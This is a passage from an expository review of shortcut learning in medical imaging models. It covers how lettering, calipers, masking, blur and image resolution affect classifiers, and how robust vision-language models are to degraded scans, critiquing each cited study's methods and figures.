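| Lettering covered by a black box | 0.857 | Bones and other anatomy, in 91% of maps |
| Lettering alone | 0.638 | – |

The network given only the lettering reached an AUC of 0.638, clearly better than chance, so the lettering in MURA must differ between normal and abnormal examinations. One mark would produce this AUC, by the formula for a single marker, if it appeared 28 percentage points more often on abnormal images. The result does not show which property of the lettering is responsible. For instance, initials might belong to staff who work mainly in the emergency department, or a style of letter might belong to one X-ray room.

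The score of 0.638 also does not show that the network trained on the original images used the lettering, although the heat maps suggest that it did. A network that relied on the lettering alone would have scored about 0.64, and this one scored 0.844, so much of its ability must have come from the bones. Heat maps can highlight the lettering in nine out of ten images even if the lettering accounts for less than nine-tenths of the performance.

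Covering the lettering raised the AUC by 0.013, or 13 more correctly ranked pairs in every 1,000. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the team trained only one network per condition, and chance variation in training could account for part of a gap this small. The direction of the change is more informative than its size, because the test images came from the same collection, where lettering helps to predict the label, and a network without that shortcut might have been expected to do worse. Apparently the network could get the same information from the bones, and the lettering may have acted partly as noise. Covering it would help most at a hospital with different lettering habits, which this comparison did not include.

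In Medical Xpress' *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (2021), Yi recommends that people who assemble datasets record features like these, and that developers consider covering them before training. Covering lettering with a black box hides its content but still shows where it was and how much space it took up.

Neural networks can read the lead letters that mark left or right on a radiograph. In *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs*, Filice and Frantz (2019) wanted software that would find radiographs whose records give the wrong side or none. They trained a network on 9,437 radiographs of nine body parts to answer "left", "right" or "unknown", and took the lead marker in the image as the correct answer. The network reached an AUC of 0.999 on images shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. It also gave the correct side for two images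 whose letters were so badly cut off that the human reviewers had labelled them "unknown". One of its few mistakes was on a marker that also carried staff initials, and Filice and Frantz suspect that an initial R or L can mislead the network. In another case, metal implants about as dense as lead seem to have confused it.

A network that tells left from right accurately may not be reading the letter that marks the side. The network in *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* identified the side correctly in 99.8% of images from its own hospital and 99.9% of images from elsewhere. In a frontal view of the knee, the thinner of the two lower leg bones lies on the outer side, so the network could have used the bones alone. Testing it with the letter covered, and again with the letter swapped, would show which cue it uses.

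### Six ways to remove marks from a fetal scan

On fetal growth scans, the text and caliper pattern depend on which part of the baby is in view, so a network could recognise the view from these marks alone. In *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a network to sort images into head, abdomen, femur (thigh bone) and "other", and compared six ways of removing the marks beforehand.

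In their database, the marks on the tissue were always yellow. A program selected the yellow pixels and widened the selection slightly so that neighbouring strokes joined up. It also blacked out everything outside the cone-shaped scan area, where the machine prints grey and blue text. Four of the methods then fill the selected pixels directly:

1. The black box method covers each connected group of marked pixels with the smallest black rectangle that contains it.
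2. The noise method widens each rectangle by five pixels on every side and computes the mean and standard deviation of the unmarked pixels inside. It then replaces the marked pixels with random values that have the same mean and a tenth of the standard deviation.
3. Bilinear interpolation fills each marked pixel with a weighted average of unmarked pixels nearby.
4. Fast marching starts at the edge of the marked area and works inwards, estimating each pixel from the known pixels around it.

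The other two methods use neural networks, which redraw the image in patches of 300 by 240 pixels:

5. A U-Net, a network that takes in an image and produces another of the same size, learns to turn marked images into the interpolated versions from method 3.
6. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns from artificial pairs. The team pasted real marks at random positions onto interpolated images and trained the network to restore them.

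Both networks thus learned from images that method 3 had already filled in, which limits how much better than method 3 they could become.

The team trained the classifier on 2,830 images, all marked, and repeated the training ten times with resampled data. They tested it on 423 marked and 391 unmarked images from the same national database, and on 9,056 unmarked images from another country. They then repeated the experiment with a training set in which 23% of the images were unmarked. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

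| Removal method | Marked test images | Unmarked test images | Other country | Unmarked, after mixed training | Other country, after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 85.6 | 80.5 | 87.4 | 84.7 |
| Black box | 96.3 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 92.5 | 80.9 |
| Noise | 95.8 | 92.9 | 80.6 | 93.5 | 82.9 |
| Interpolation | 96.1 | 93.7 | 80.3 | 94.6 | 82.8 |
| Fast marching | 96.7 | 93.8 | 80.8 | 94.5 | 83.1 |
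| U-Net | 96.5 | 93.8 | 79.4 | 94.7 | 81.3 |
| GAN | 95.9 | 92.7 | 80.4 | 93.6 | 83.0 |

When no marks were removed, accuracy was 97.0% on marked images and 85.6% on unmarked ones. Sonographers put calipers on the best frame they can get and leave the others unmarked. A doctor scored image quality from 0 to 10, and the unmarked images scored lower on average for all three views (2.9 against 3.8 for heads, 2.5 against 3.2 for abdomens and 4.5 against 5.1 for femurs). Some of the errors on unmarked images may therefore be due to poorer image quality rather than the missing marks.

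Comparing the methods on the same 391 unmarked images avoids this problem, because image quality is then the same for every method. Interpolation, fast marching and the U-Net each raised accuracy by about 8 points, so the original classifier must have depended on something these methods removed. A gap of 2 to 3 points remains between marked and unmarked images. Mikolaj and colleagues attribute it to image quality, but the filled areas may also contribute, since several methods left visible remnants where the marks had been. A classifier could also learn to rely on those remnants, which are absent from images that never had marks.

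Mixing unmarked images into the training set, by itself, raised accuracy on unmarked images only slightly, from 85.6% to 87.4%. Apparently, a network can keep using the marks when 77% of the training images still have them.

No method improved accuracy on the images from the other country. After mixed training, the untreated classifier scored highest there (84.7%), and the black box and U-Net versions did significantly worse (p = 0.013 and p = 0.011). The evidence that removal does harm is weak, because a strict correction for comparing six methods with one baseline would require p below about 0.008. The absence of a benefit is more surprising, because these images had no marks either. Unlike the home images, they include scans from the second trimester, and 47% of them belong to "other", compared with 10% of the home test images. A classifier that relies on marks may default to "other" when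 there are none, which is often correct in this collection. The paper gives only overall accuracy, so readers cannot check this explanation.

### Calipers placed on a frozen image

Segmentation models might seem less exposed to shortcuts than classifiers, because they must label every pixel and a few caliper crosses cannot supply all those labels. Lin and colleagues, from the same Danish group, tested this with 3,775 third-trimester images showing the fetal head, abdomen and femur and the mother's cervix. They trained a model to outline 13 anatomical structures on images with text and calipers, then tested it on held-out images, both as stored and with the marks removed by inpainting.

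They also used their 110 screen recordings of sonographers adding text and calipers to a frozen image. A model that ignores the marks would draw the same outline on the first and last frames. The researchers measured the agreement between the two outlines with the Dice coefficient, both for the original model and for one they had trained on cleaned images.

| View | Dice with marks (%) | Dice after removal (%) | Agreement between first and last frame, original model (%) | Agreement, model trained on cleaned images (%) |
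|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.0 | 70.9 | 89.1 | 98.4 |
| Abdomen | 82.1 | 78.9 | 94.8 | 98.5 |
| Femur | 93.8 | 91.8 | 91.5 | 95.4 |
| Cervix | 76.3 | 71.8 | 82.4 | 97.0 |

The loss of 2 to 6 points after removal could come partly from the inpainting, which may have blurred a boundary that the model needed. The recordings rule this out, because the original model's outlines changed there without any editing by the researchers. That model's standard deviations range from 10 to 20 points. Since agreement cannot exceed 100%, a spread this wide around an average near 90% implies that the outline changed very little in many recordings and a great deal in some.

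The last two columns measure consistency, not accuracy, because they compare a model's outlines with each other rather than with a doctor's. A model could draw the same wrong outline on both frames. Still, inconsistency is a practical problem for a model that highlights organs during a live scan. Lin and colleagues explain that the marks do not make a model invent organs, but a model that has always seen calipers next to a structure may fail to outline it when the calipers are missing.

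According to Lin and colleagues, removing calipers has not been a standard step in fetal ultrasound segmentation. Bunnell and colleagues make a similar complaint about BUSI, a widely used breast ultrasound dataset, and cite several papers that do not mention filtering out images with calipers before training or testing.

### Thyroid nodules with and without marks

The largest effect comes from detecting thyroid nodules, where the marks nearly give the answer. A thyroid nodule is a lump in the gland at the front of the neck, and doctors usually measure it with two or four calipers. Yao, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Texture Synthesis Based Thyroid Nodule Detection From Medical Ultrasound Images*, trained a model to draw a box around each nodule, using 1,791 marked images from a Chinese hospital's archives.

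For the test, they collected 668 images without marks and had clinicians add marks to a copy of each. Both versions therefore show the same patients at the same image quality, which was not true of the fetal test sets. They scored the models by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and is high when a model finds most nodules and draws few false boxes. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 30% of the total area the two boxes covered.

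| Training images | Test images with marks | The same images without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with marks | 99.5% | 27.5% |
| Marks removed by hand in Photoshop | 73.8% | 83.4% |
| Marks removed by an inpainting network | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| Some real marks removed and fake ones added elsewhere | 98.6% | 76.2% |

The model trained on the original images scored 99.5% when the marks were present but missed more than half of the nodules when they were absent. A developer who tested it on held-out images from the same archive would have seen only the higher score. A model trained on inpainted images performed equally well with and without marks.

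Yao and colleagues also placed fake groups of crosses away from the nodules and deleted some of the real crosses, so that a cross no longer reliably indicated a nodule. This helped considerably, but the model still scored 22 points higher on marked images, so it continued to rely partly on the crosses. Removing the marks by hand worked less well than automatic inpainting, which the researchers attribute to the inpainting network's ability to borrow texture from other parts of the image. The manual retouching may also have left slight traces next to the nodules.

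Another experiment shows that balancing the marks between the groups may not be enough. The team cut out small regions with and without nodules and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Every nodule region had the doctors' marks, and the team added fake marks to every region without a nodule, so the presence of a mark gave no information about the label. The classifier was 98.4% accurate on test regions marked the same way. Its accuracy fell to 76.7% when the regions without nodules had no fake marks, and to 64.5% when no region had any marks. Guessing would score about 51%. The network had probably learned to tell the doctors' marks from the fake ones.

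The researchers then changed the training objective and left the images as they were. Their method, the variational information bottleneck, limits how much a network can retain about its input. If X is the image, Y the correct answer and Z the network's internal summary of the image, training tries to maximise

I(Z, Y) − β·I(Z, X),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a summary that predicts the answer. The second penalises a summary for everything it retains about the image, and β sets the size of the penalty. Accuracy in the three tests was now 95.4%, 93.0% and 95.9%, so the classifier did as well without marks as with them.

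The improvement is striking, but the formula does not fully explain it. A mark that predicts the answer takes little information to store, so it is not obvious why the penalty alone would make the network discard it. All the images came from 300 patients at one hospital, so the method may not work as well elsewhere.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo-DM*, have since found the same pattern in a larger and more varied collection. They assembled about 20,000 pairs of marked and clean ultrasound images from several makes of scanner, covering abdominal organs, pregnancies, the uterus, the prostate and other areas. When tested on clean images, a detector trained on marked images located its targets less accurately than one trained on clean images. Removing the marks before training closed much of the gap.

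### Marks that act as noise

Removing marks can also raise a model's score on images from the hospital that supplied its training images. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ovarian tumor diagnosis using deep convolutional neural networks*, sorted 1,613 ultrasound images from a hospital in Seoul into normal ovaries, malignant tumours and three types of benign tumour. They trained a network to remove calipers and text, using 171 pairs of images that staff had saved before and after adding the marks. A classifier given the cleaned images was 83.3% accurate over the five groups and detected 86.7% of the malignant tumours. The same type of classifier given the original images was 74.2% accurate and detected 71.5% of the malignant tumours.

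If the marks had been a strong shortcut, the classifier trained on the original images should have scored higher, because its test images had the same kinds of marks. Its lower score suggests that the marks mostly hid or distorted the texture that distinguishes one kind of tumour from another. All four kinds presumably had calipers, so the calipers would not have helped the classifier tell them apart. In the thyroid study, however, calipers marked the nodule's location.

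However, Jung and colleagues' network redraws the whole image, so it may have smoothed out speckle or differences between the hospital's three makes of scanner as well as removing the marks. Redrawing the images while keeping the marks would have been a useful control.

### Traces left by the edit

Removing a mark from an image requires a guess about the tissue underneath, while adding one is exact because every pixel it covers is known. The recordings of frozen scans and the marked copies of thyroid images avoid the guess because people added the marks to clean images. Most other studies had only marked images and had to remove the marks.

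With matched pairs, Wang and colleagues could measure how closely their program's guess matched the true clean image. The signal-to-noise ratios they report imply that the main version was off by roughly 2.4 brightness levels out of 255 over the whole picture, but by about 12 levels in the area where the marks had been. An older approach, in which one network locates the marks and a general-purpose image generator fills them in, was off by 20 levels or more in that area. Wang and colleagues warn that a program has little information to work from when a mark is large or covers a subtle structure. Calipers usually sit on the edge of a lesion, and doctors use the shape of that edge, among other things, to judge whether the lesion is malignant.

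A poor guess at what lay under a marking matters less if it affects every group of images equally. But if only the images with lesions had calipers, only those images contain filled-in patches, and a model can use the patches as a new shortcut. A person may not notice them, and the researchers may believe they have solved the problem.

A result in *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* may be an example. Lu, She and colleagues (2025) collected liver ultrasound images from eight Chinese hospitals, removed the marks with two networks, and had a radiologist check the results. They trained two models on only the cleaned images, one to find lesions and one to separate benign lesions from malignant ones, and tested both on images with the marks removed and with the marks left in.

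Neither model was trained on images with calipers, but the lesion finder did significantly better when the marks were present. Its sensitivity, accuracy and AUC rose, while its specificity (the share of lesion-free images correctly identified as clear) fell slightly. Lu and colleagues suggest that the marks guided the model to the lesion, but it isn't clear why marks absent from its training would do that. The model may respond to any small, bright, sharp object, or it may have learned from the patches left by removing marks that disturbed texture tends to appear beside a lesion. The study did not test either explanation. The classifier did worse overall with the marks present, probably because they covered features it needed.

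Other teams treat removal as a routine preparation step. *Improved cystic hygroma detection from prenatal imaging using ultrasound-specific self-supervised representation learning* (2025) selects coloured pixels and fills them in from the surrounding area using fluid-flow equations. The stated reason for this choice is that the method adds no artificial patterns that could bias a model. Mikolaj and colleagues found visible remnants with similar methods, so this claim needs testing, for example by training a network to tell filled patches from untouched ones. In *Self-Supervised Ultrasound Representation Learning for Renal Anomaly Prediction in Prenatal Imaging* (2025), the researchers checked every image by hand after removing the overlays, which catches leftover strokes but not small changes in texture. *MedQA-MM* (2026) removes arrows from medical exam images, and its editing instructions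 include repeat attempts to remove faint ghost strokes and the soft edges of lines.

Edits that add something realistic can also leave traces. *RoentMod* (2025) describes an image generator that adds a chosen disease to a normal chest radiograph. Adding one finding also changed every tested model's scores for unrelated findings. For example, adding fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) changed the predicted probability of a hernia. The researchers interpret this as shortcut learning, which is probably partly right, since diseases that often occur together in the training data can become cues for one another. But two of the models tended to predict pulmonary oedema on the edited images whichever disease the generator had added. Oedema appears as a haze over the lungs, and a generator that slightly softens an image could produce a similar effect. A fair control would be to run the image through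 the generator without adding a disease, just as DeGrave and colleagues pasted random patches into radiographs to check their marker swap.

### Removing the organ instead of the marks

Unlike removing a suspected mark, removing the organ tests for all shortcuts at once, because a model that still performs well must be using something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, applied this test to 93,203 chest radiographs from PadChest, a Spanish collection in which Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues had already detected pneumonia from images with the lungs removed. They prepared five versions of every image: the full image, the image without the lungs, the image without a rectangle containing the lungs, the lungs alone, and the rectangle alone. They trained a separate set of models on each version and tested every model on all five.

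The most surprising result was for pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, in the models trained on full images. Their AUC was 0.86 on images without lungs and 0.47, slightly below chance, on images that showed only the lungs. These scores could arise even if the models had not ignored the lungs. Effusion collects around the lung, not inside it, so a mask that follows the lung's outline may leave most of the fluid in the "no lungs" image and little in the "only lungs" image. The AUC of 0.91 on the rectangle alone, which includes the area around the lungs, supports this explanation. An isolated lung on a black background also looks unlike anything these models had seen in training, which could lower their scores even if they had learned the right signs.

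Removing the whole rectangle takes away the lungs, the heart and most of the surrounding space. Models trained and tested on what was left still had AUCs of at least 0.74, with the lowest for pneumonia. A radiology resident with five years of experience also read 75 images. Those with either the lungs or the whole rectangle removed included 35 instances of disease, of which the resident identified two. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are missing. So the models were using information that a trained reader either could not see or would not regard as a sign of disease. This comparison is approximate because the resident read few images and did not know the direction of the X-ray beam.

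Sourget and colleagues then tested the models on 22,004 full images from the NIH collection. Models trained without the lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63 on the five conditions, as expected if they had learned quirks of PadChest. But models trained on the lungs alone scored only slightly higher, at 0.51 to 0.67, and models trained on full images reached 0.56 to 0.72. The models trained on masked images had not been given unmasked ones before, so part of their drop in performance may come from the change of format rather than the change of hospital.

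The same team repeated the experiment on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors diagnose it from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and especially from the size of the pale cup in the disc's centre relative to the whole disc. Here the models relied on the disc, as they should, with an AUC of 0.78 when only the disc was visible and between 0.44 and 0.58 when it was removed.

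A second test cast doubt on this result. The researchers slightly enlarged the mask for the images with glaucoma but not for the healthy ones, and the AUC of the model that saw only the disc rose to 1.0. The model had therefore been responding to the size of the visible area, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. Showing the model only the correct organ had not forced it to use the correct feature of that organ. The test also shows how easily a mask's shape can reveal the diagnosis if researchers draw it differently for sick and healthy patients.

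Masking can be used to train models as well as test them. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), the researchers blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin of either 15 or 50 pixels around them before training. The wider margin kept some of the information that the narrow one removed. A ResNet-50 network trained with the wider margin recognised five abnormalities about as well as one trained on full images, and was better at recognising radiographs with no abnormality. The areas far from the lungs, where most letters sit, were therefore not necessary for this task. However, the training and test images were splits of the same data, so any shortcut that remained inside the margin would still have raised the score.

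## Experiments on blur and image sharpness

Most experiments on sharpness start from sharp images, blur or shrink them, and measure what changes. Researchers add blur rather than remove it because blur affects every pixel, including those that show the disease, so any edit that removed it would also alter the evidence. Letters and calipers take up only a small part of the image, so a researcher can cover a letter with a box or fill in a caliper.

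### What averaging does to fine detail

Software usually simulates blur by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve, called a Gaussian kernel, so near neighbours count for more than distant ones. A neighbour x pixels across and y pixels up gets the weight

w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/(2σ²)) / (2πσ²),

where σ sets the width of the blur in pixels.

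Suppose a hairline fracture shows up as a vertical line one pixel wide and 100 brightness levels darker than the bone around it. After a blur with σ = 1, the line is only 40 levels darker at its centre, and the pixels on either side are 24 levels darker. With σ = 2, the centre is 20 levels darker. The total darkness is the same, but it is now spread across a faint band that is hard to tell from normal bone texture.

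Blur affects large structures much less. A striped pattern that repeats every P pixels keeps a fraction exp(−2π²σ²/P²) of its contrast. At σ = 2, that is 95% for stripes 40 pixels apart, 45% at 10 pixels and under 1% at 4 pixels. A blur that erases the fracture barely changes the outline of the heart. Blur also averages out grain, the random variation in brightness from pixel to pixel, so a slight blur can make a large, faint shadow easier to see.

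Real blur is less regular. A patient who moves during an X-ray smears the image in the direction of the movement. A structural MRI scan of the brain takes about five minutes, and according to *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI*, movement during that time can cause blurring, ghosting (faint displaced copies of the anatomy) and fine concentric arcs.

### What shrinking removes

Shrinking an image also averages neighbouring pixels. If a radiograph 2,240 pixels wide is shrunk to 224 by 224, each new pixel averages a block of about 10 by 10 old ones, and the one-pixel fracture line fades from 100 levels to 10. On a chest radiograph 35 cm wide, each new pixel covers 1.6 mm of the patient. Enlarging the image again doesn't restore the lost detail.

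Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, compared the same kinds of network trained at 224 and at 512 pixels, using 816,183 chest radiographs from seven collections. Across the six adult collections, the median gain from the larger size was about 0.01 in AUC, or 10 more correctly ranked pairs in every 1,000. AUC improved most for small lesions and findings that depend on a sharp boundary, and hardly changed for findings that involve large structures, as the formula for stripes would predict.

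Increasing the resolution from 512 to 1,024 pixels helped much less. Only two of 15 comparisons on three collections showed a significant gain, and the larger gain was 0.01. Some networks got considerably worse, in one case by 0.079. Higher resolution doesn't remove information, so these losses probably reflect the difficulty of training on larger images. In the one collection of children's radiographs, no network gained consistently from more pixels. The researchers do not establish why, but its test set is the smallest, with 1,397 images, and may be too small to reveal a small effect.

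An average over many diseases can hide a large loss on one of them. In *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection*, Buyukdemirci and Saritas (2026) trained 18 lesion detectors on mammograms at six sizes, from 512 by 416 to 1,600 by 1,280 pixels, and kept each detector's other settings as similar as possible. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, the 0-to-1 measure used in the thyroid study. The median score rose from 0.367 to 0.441 for the smallest third of masses. It rose by 0.007 for medium masses and by 0.032 for large ones.

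The pattern is plausible, but the sizes of the gains are uncertain. The researchers dropped the 51 of their 108 combinations of detector and image size that scored below 0.60 on the test images, so the medians at different sizes come from partly different detectors. They also trained with a single random seed, and each size group contains only about 80 masses. Even the largest images in the study were less than half as wide as the originals, which measure up to 3,580 by 2,812 pixels.

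Shrinking images does not protect a model from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues trained a network that could recognise which hospital an image came from at 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, an image may lose small signs of disease but keep the cues to its source.

### Whether sicker patients have blurrier images

Krag, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI*, measured how often movement affected the images of 775 patients with suspected stroke at a Danish hospital. Two radiology residents independently checked each brain scan, and the team recorded motion only when both saw it, which happened in 57 scans (7.4%).

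Of the 176 patients with a weak or paralysed limb, 15% had motion on their scans, compared with 5% of the others. After allowing for age and other factors, the odds of motion were 2.36 times as high in patients with limb symptoms. Each additional decade of age multiplied the odds by 1.6.

In the published counts, motion appeared in 10.6% (23 of 216) of patients with a fresh ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery, and in 6.1% (34 of 559) of those without one. By the formula for a single marker, a model that detected only motion would reach an AUC of 0.52 for stroke. Motion was linked to stroke in this hospital, but it would help a model very little. The true figure could be somewhat different, because the residents often disagreed, individually seeing motion in 11% to 25% of scans.

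The link can be stronger in other diseases. *Towards accurate and unbiased imaging-based differentiation of Parkinson’s disease, progressive supranuclear palsy* compares healthy people with patients who have Parkinson's disease or one of two rarer disorders that resemble it. Motion exceeded the researchers' limit in 26% of patients and 10% of healthy controls. Among patients, the rate was 37% in progressive supranuclear palsy and 28% in corticobasal syndrome, but only 9% in Parkinson's disease.

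*Fast 3 T nigral hyperintensity magnetic resonance imaging in Parkinson's disease* also reports no significant difference in motion between 20 patients and 25 controls. That sample could detect only a large difference, but together the two results weaken the common example of a Parkinson's tremor blurring the scan. The rarer disorders are a better example, because a model that recognised only excessive motion would separate patients with progressive supranuclear palsy from healthy people with an AUC of about 0.64. The researchers warn that differences in motion may have inflated the near-perfect accuracies in earlier studies.

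Head motion can also make a healthy person's MRI scan look slightly more like a dementia patient's. *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI* cites evidence that the more a person moves, the less grey matter the standard software measures, and grey matter loss is a sign of dementia. Careful inspection of the images may not solve this. *Quantifying MR head motion in the Rhineland Study* cites work that detected the effects of motion even in scans that had passed visual checks.

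All of these measurements come from MRI. For bedside radiographs, the argument is based on longer exposure times and sicker patients. A count of blurred images by diagnosis would be more convincing.

### A network trained to detect sharpness

Images can also differ in sharpness because of the machine, the manufacturer's processing software or how the file was saved. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for finding such differences in a dataset before training a disease model on it.

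Researchers randomly split 46,894 normal chest radiographs from a Boston hospital into two halves. They altered the sharpness of every image in one half, then trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since all the patients were healthy and the split was random, the network could succeed only by detecting the alteration. They trained a second detector in the same way for contrast, and repeated the process with five types of network, from VGG-16 (2014) to ConvNeXt (2022).

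Each detector then had to pass two tests on 25,317 radiographs from Henry Ford Health, a hospital group in Michigan. The radiographs of patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and months, so Zhang and colleagues expected no systematic difference in sharpness between the two groups. To pass the first test, a detector had to score close to 0.5 at separating the groups. The five sharpness detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.56, and the contrast detectors between 0.47 and 0.49.

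For the second test, the team altered the sharpness or contrast of only the COVID-19 images, and every detector scored 1.00. When they altered only the negative images, every detector scored 0.00, which also separates the two groups perfectly but in reverse. These scores show that both old and new networks can learn global sharpness as easily as they learn a letter in the corner of an image.

The team then applied the detectors to five other collections. Four contained COVID-19 patients and negative controls. The fifth contained 1,000 real normal radiographs and 943 artificial ones made by the image generator RoentGen, so an AUC far from 0.5 there means the detector could separate real from generated images.

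| Collection | Sharpness detector (AUC) | Contrast detector (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx, a public collection | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin hospitals | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV, 11 hospitals in the Valencia region | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, many institutions | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Real and generated radiographs | 0.37 | 0.05 |

COVIDx was the only COVID-19 collection whose two groups differed greatly. To find out whether this mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained one COVID-19 model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images, then tested both on images from other sources.

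| Training images | Same collection | Wisconsin | BIMCV | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The model with the perfect internal score did worse than the other model on all the external data, so a developer choosing between them by internal score would have picked the weaker one.

An AUC of 0.05 means that contrast alone nearly always distinguished the generated radiographs from real ones. The two also differed in sharpness. This makes it more plausible that the generator in the RoentMod study also changed the overall look of its images.

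### Other explanations for the COVIDx result

The two tables fit together well, but they do not prove that sharpness caused the COVIDx model to fail. The two groups in COVIDx also differed in contrast, and the contrast detector scored 0.81, nearly as high as the sharpness detector's 0.84. The groups may also have differed in letters, annotations or patients' ages, as in the mixed collections described earlier. The disease model scored 1.00, so it was either measuring sharpness more finely than the sharpness detector or also using other cues.

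The researchers converted the original files from every hospital collection to smaller images in one standard way, but for COVIDx they resized the published images directly. This difference alone could not have produced an AUC of 0.84, because it applied to both the positive and the negative images, and the AUC compares only those two groups. However, the detectors had passed their tests on images prepared the standard way, so on COVIDx they may have responded partly to something other than sharpness, such as traces of file compression.

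In the second test, the team altered the images the same way as in training, so the perfect scores do not show how well a detector recognises natural differences between two scanners. Neither test included a sharpness detector applied to images altered only in contrast. Changing contrast makes edges steeper or flatter, so the sharpness and contrast detectors might partly respond to the same thing.

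The first test also assumes that the Henry Ford reference images have no difference in sharpness. The DenseNet-121 version of the sharpness detector, which produced the figures in the table of collections, scored 0.56 on them. If the assumption is correct, the detector must be reacting slightly to the disease, perhaps because COVID-19 makes the lungs look hazy. If the detector is right, the reference images do differ slightly in sharpness, which could happen if sicker patients had more bedside radiographs. Either way, a score between 0.45 and 0.56 is too close to chance to interpret, and the 0.84 for COVIDx is well outside that range.

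COVIDx positives and negatives therefore very probably differ in sharpness, and a model trained on COVIDx clearly learns something that does not hold at other hospitals. To test whether the first causes the second, researchers would have to match the sharpness of the two groups, retrain the model and see whether its scores at other hospitals improve. Zhang and colleagues leave such corrections to future work. The sharpness difference suggested by their detectors could still explain why the blackout in Dhont and colleagues' experiment had so little effect, because covering everything outside the lungs removes the letters but does not change how sharp the lungs are.

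### Degrading the test images

Blur can also act as noise. To measure the harm, researchers degrade an existing model's test images by controlled amounts and record how much its performance falls. Recent benchmarks of this kind mostly test vision-language models.

The severity levels need a common scale, since a blur of two pixels and a rotation of two degrees are not comparable. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the structural similarity index, which compares two images in local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 when they are identical. For each of 40 kinds of degradation, a program searched for the setting that brought the index into a target range, from 0.90–0.98 at the mildest level to 0.50–0.59 at the most severe.

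The experiments tested three medical vision-language models (LLaVA-Med, MedGemma and MedGemma 1.5) and two general ones (GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The effect of blur depended strongly on the task.

| Task | Most damaging changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Answering multiple-choice questions | Motion blur and Gaussian blur | About 8 percentage points |
| Drawing a box around a finding, after extra training | File compression and grain | About 33 percentage points |
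| Writing a caption | None stood out | Under 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The small drop in caption scores is weak evidence of robustness, because the scoring method counts words shared with a reference caption. A caption can share many words with the reference by naming the right organ and type of scan, without describing the lesion.

In question answering, the loss of accuracy varied far more between models than between kinds of degradation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate model on clean images (67.0%), lost 36.1 points, while MedGemma lost 3.1. Gemini's loss is too large to be consistent with the average loss of about 8 points for the worst degradation if both figures cover the same models and severities, so they presumably summarise different conditions.

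Cui and colleagues also tested two models that outline structures, on skin photographs, endoscopy, eye photographs and brain MRI. Brain MRI was the only radiology task, and its outlines worsened least. Among the general degradations, the most damaging was pixelation, which replaces small blocks of the image with squares of a single brightness and so resembles shrinking. Performance fell nearly twice as much in models adapted with LoRA, which saves computation by training a few added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged, as in models in which training could change every weight.

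Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2, BiomedCLIP and MedGemma on 200 images each of brain MRI, chest X-ray and retinal scans. They added motion, grain, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation and asked the models whether each image was normal or diseased. Average accuracy on clean images was 0.645 for MRI and about 0.60 for the other two, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Weak artefacts lowered accuracy by a relative 3% for MRI, 9% for retinal scans and 10% for X-rays. These declines look modest partly because accuracy on clean images was already close to chance.

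On chest X-rays with weak artefacts, the Claude models became less accurate overall but detected a larger share of the diseased images. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models mistook the artefacts for lesions, because lung disease and some artefacts both appear as added whiteness. A few changes to the images helped. For example, cropping the edges of MRI scans raised one Claude model's accuracy by 13%, probably because it removed blank background around the head.

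*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, with 24,894 questions, 18 types of degradation and 40 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three radiologists set the two severity levels. At the lower level, the diagnostic features were still intact, and at the higher level, a diagnosis was difficult but possible. Accuracy fell as severity rose.

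They also measured confidence by asking each question several times and computing

C = 1 − H/log K,

where K is the number of possible answers and H is the entropy of the model's replies, a measure of how evenly they are spread. C is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0 if it chooses every option equally often. Confidence stayed high while accuracy fell, so the gap between them widened. This measure records consistency, however, and a model that always picks the same option when it cannot see the lesion would score 1 without being confident in any ordinary sense.

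In *Perceive and Calibrate*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated patient movement in X-rays and MRI, but their main comparison used CT scans with streaks caused by taking too few X-ray views. On questions with a fixed set of answers, GPT-5-Mini lost 1.4 points of accuracy, GPT-4o-mini lost 5.0, and two open models, InternVL-3 and Qwen2.5-VL, lost 11 to 13. Lingshu, a medical model, also lost only 1.4 points, but its training data included the dataset the questions came from, so it may have remembered some answers. Lingshu's score on open-ended questions fell by 15 points.

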